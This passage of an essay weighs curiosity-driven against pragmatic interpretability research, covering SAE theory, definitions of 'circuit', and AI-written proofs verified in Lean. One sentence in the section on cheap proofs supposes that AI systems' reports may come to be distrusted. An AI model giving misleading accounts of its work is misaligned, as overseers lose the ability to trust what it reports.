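One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* raised the more fundamental objection that nobody can predict how the most important discoveries will be useful. Newton and Darwin could hardly have said how their theories would change the world, especially before they had thought of them. The commenter argued that asking researchers to justify their work by its effects within ten years would therefore discourage the best science. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps.

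The history of interpretability partly supports the objection. Shapley's theorem was about half a century old before anyone used it to explain a model's predictions, and the mathematics behind independent component analysis also took decades to become well known. But Shapley was working on game theory, and his work didn't depend on interpretability funding. Examples like his are a good argument for funding mathematics broadly, but weaker evidence on whether a safety funder with a limited budget should pay for theorems about SAEs.

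Nanda's team accepts that undirected research may produce more of the largest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it there should be. They think some of the field should do it, but that too many people already choose it because they enjoy it. Their impression is that most people in the field favour curiosity-driven work, though they are less sure how many are attempting complete reverse-engineering.

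*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to requiring interpretability methods to beat simple alternatives, such as prompting, on every task. Interpretability methods usually take more work than those alternatives, and under such a requirement the ones that survived would be those that improved a score, whether or not anyone understood the model better. Open Philanthropy set a similar requirement in its call, asking people applying interpretability to practical tasks to compare their methods with the strongest baselines that don't look inside the model. This is a reasonable way to test a tool but doesn't work well for a definition or a theorem.

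Some work with a theoretical side has had practical benefits. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by Christopher Potts of Stanford, credits the discovery of induction heads with leading to better state space models, an alternative to transformers, and causal abstraction with improving steering. Potts has worked on causal abstraction himself, and algebra was only part of how researchers found induction heads. Still, these are the kinds of results Nanda's team asks for, and they came from researchers who were trying to understand networks.

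### Foundations and definitions

Many researchers think that interpretability needs firmer foundations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of solid theoretical foundations for current methods among the field's problems. Nanda and Lindsey, who were behind the two laboratories' changes of direction, had recently co-authored this call for better foundations. They may well think that the foundations are weak but that their own teams should spend their limited time on something else.

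Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues argue that philosophers can help, for instance by separating the different things researchers mean by "feature". "Circuit" has similar problems, as CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) found in *Slouching Towards Interpretability* while trying to explain how circuits arise. The essay began from the idea that circuits compete during training, as organisms do in evolution, but the predictions changed a great deal depending on what counted as a circuit and what counted as its environment. The author had thought of these definitions as details to settle later, but came to see them as the main problem.

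Méloux and colleagues' tiny networks show why such definitions matter in practice. If a circuit is any part of a network that reproduces a behaviour, one network can have many circuits for the same behaviour. A better benchmark would not help researchers choose which to report, because they all do equally well. Downstream tests are more useful when people agree on what they are looking for but not on the best way to find it, as with detecting harmful requests. Nanda's team had a clear task and several methods to choose from, and they learned more from a few experiments than they would have from a definition.

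### When proofs become cheap

Until recently, proving a theorem took scarce expert time, which gave laboratories a good reason to prefer experiments. This has changed because AI systems now prove major theorems and write versions of their proofs that a proof checker such as Lean can verify.

Proofs that take little effort to produce could help people who design tools. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in trained SAEs before they proved that the training objective rewards it. A designer could now ask an AI system to look for such flaws in a new objective before training anything. Theorists could also try many sets of assumptions to find out which ones a result depends on. If people come to distrust AI systems' reports, as Open Philanthropy feared, they could still check a proof in Lean without trusting the system that wrote it.

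But researchers still have to decide what to prove. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from a definition of "circuit", but not that the definition describes anything important in a real network. Caraker and colleagues checked their results on SHAP in Lean, but one formula still fitted real models badly. Theorists may also be tempted to produce more results than anyone can test, a tendency that Gamella and colleagues had already seen in causal representation learning.

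A proof can also settle a question without giving anyone much understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that a score on a downstream test can replace understanding, and the same objection would apply if funders judged theorists by how many problems they solved. A theorem about networks is useful to builders only if they can tell what it implies for the network they are working on.

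Gross and colleagues suspect that the noise that weakened their compact proofs has no short explanation. If they are right, a better prover would not help, because there would be no short proof to find.

AI is also making experiments easier to run. Cammarata wants AI agents to test explanations on a scale that human researchers could never manage, and Tigges and colleagues have already used agents to experiment on neurons. So AI doesn't necessarily make theory a better investment relative to experiments, but it could make the two easier to combine. Soon after one system proved a theorem, agents could measure whether its assumptions hold in a real network. For many theorems about SAEs, though, someone would first have to find a way to test the assumptions without knowing the network's true features.
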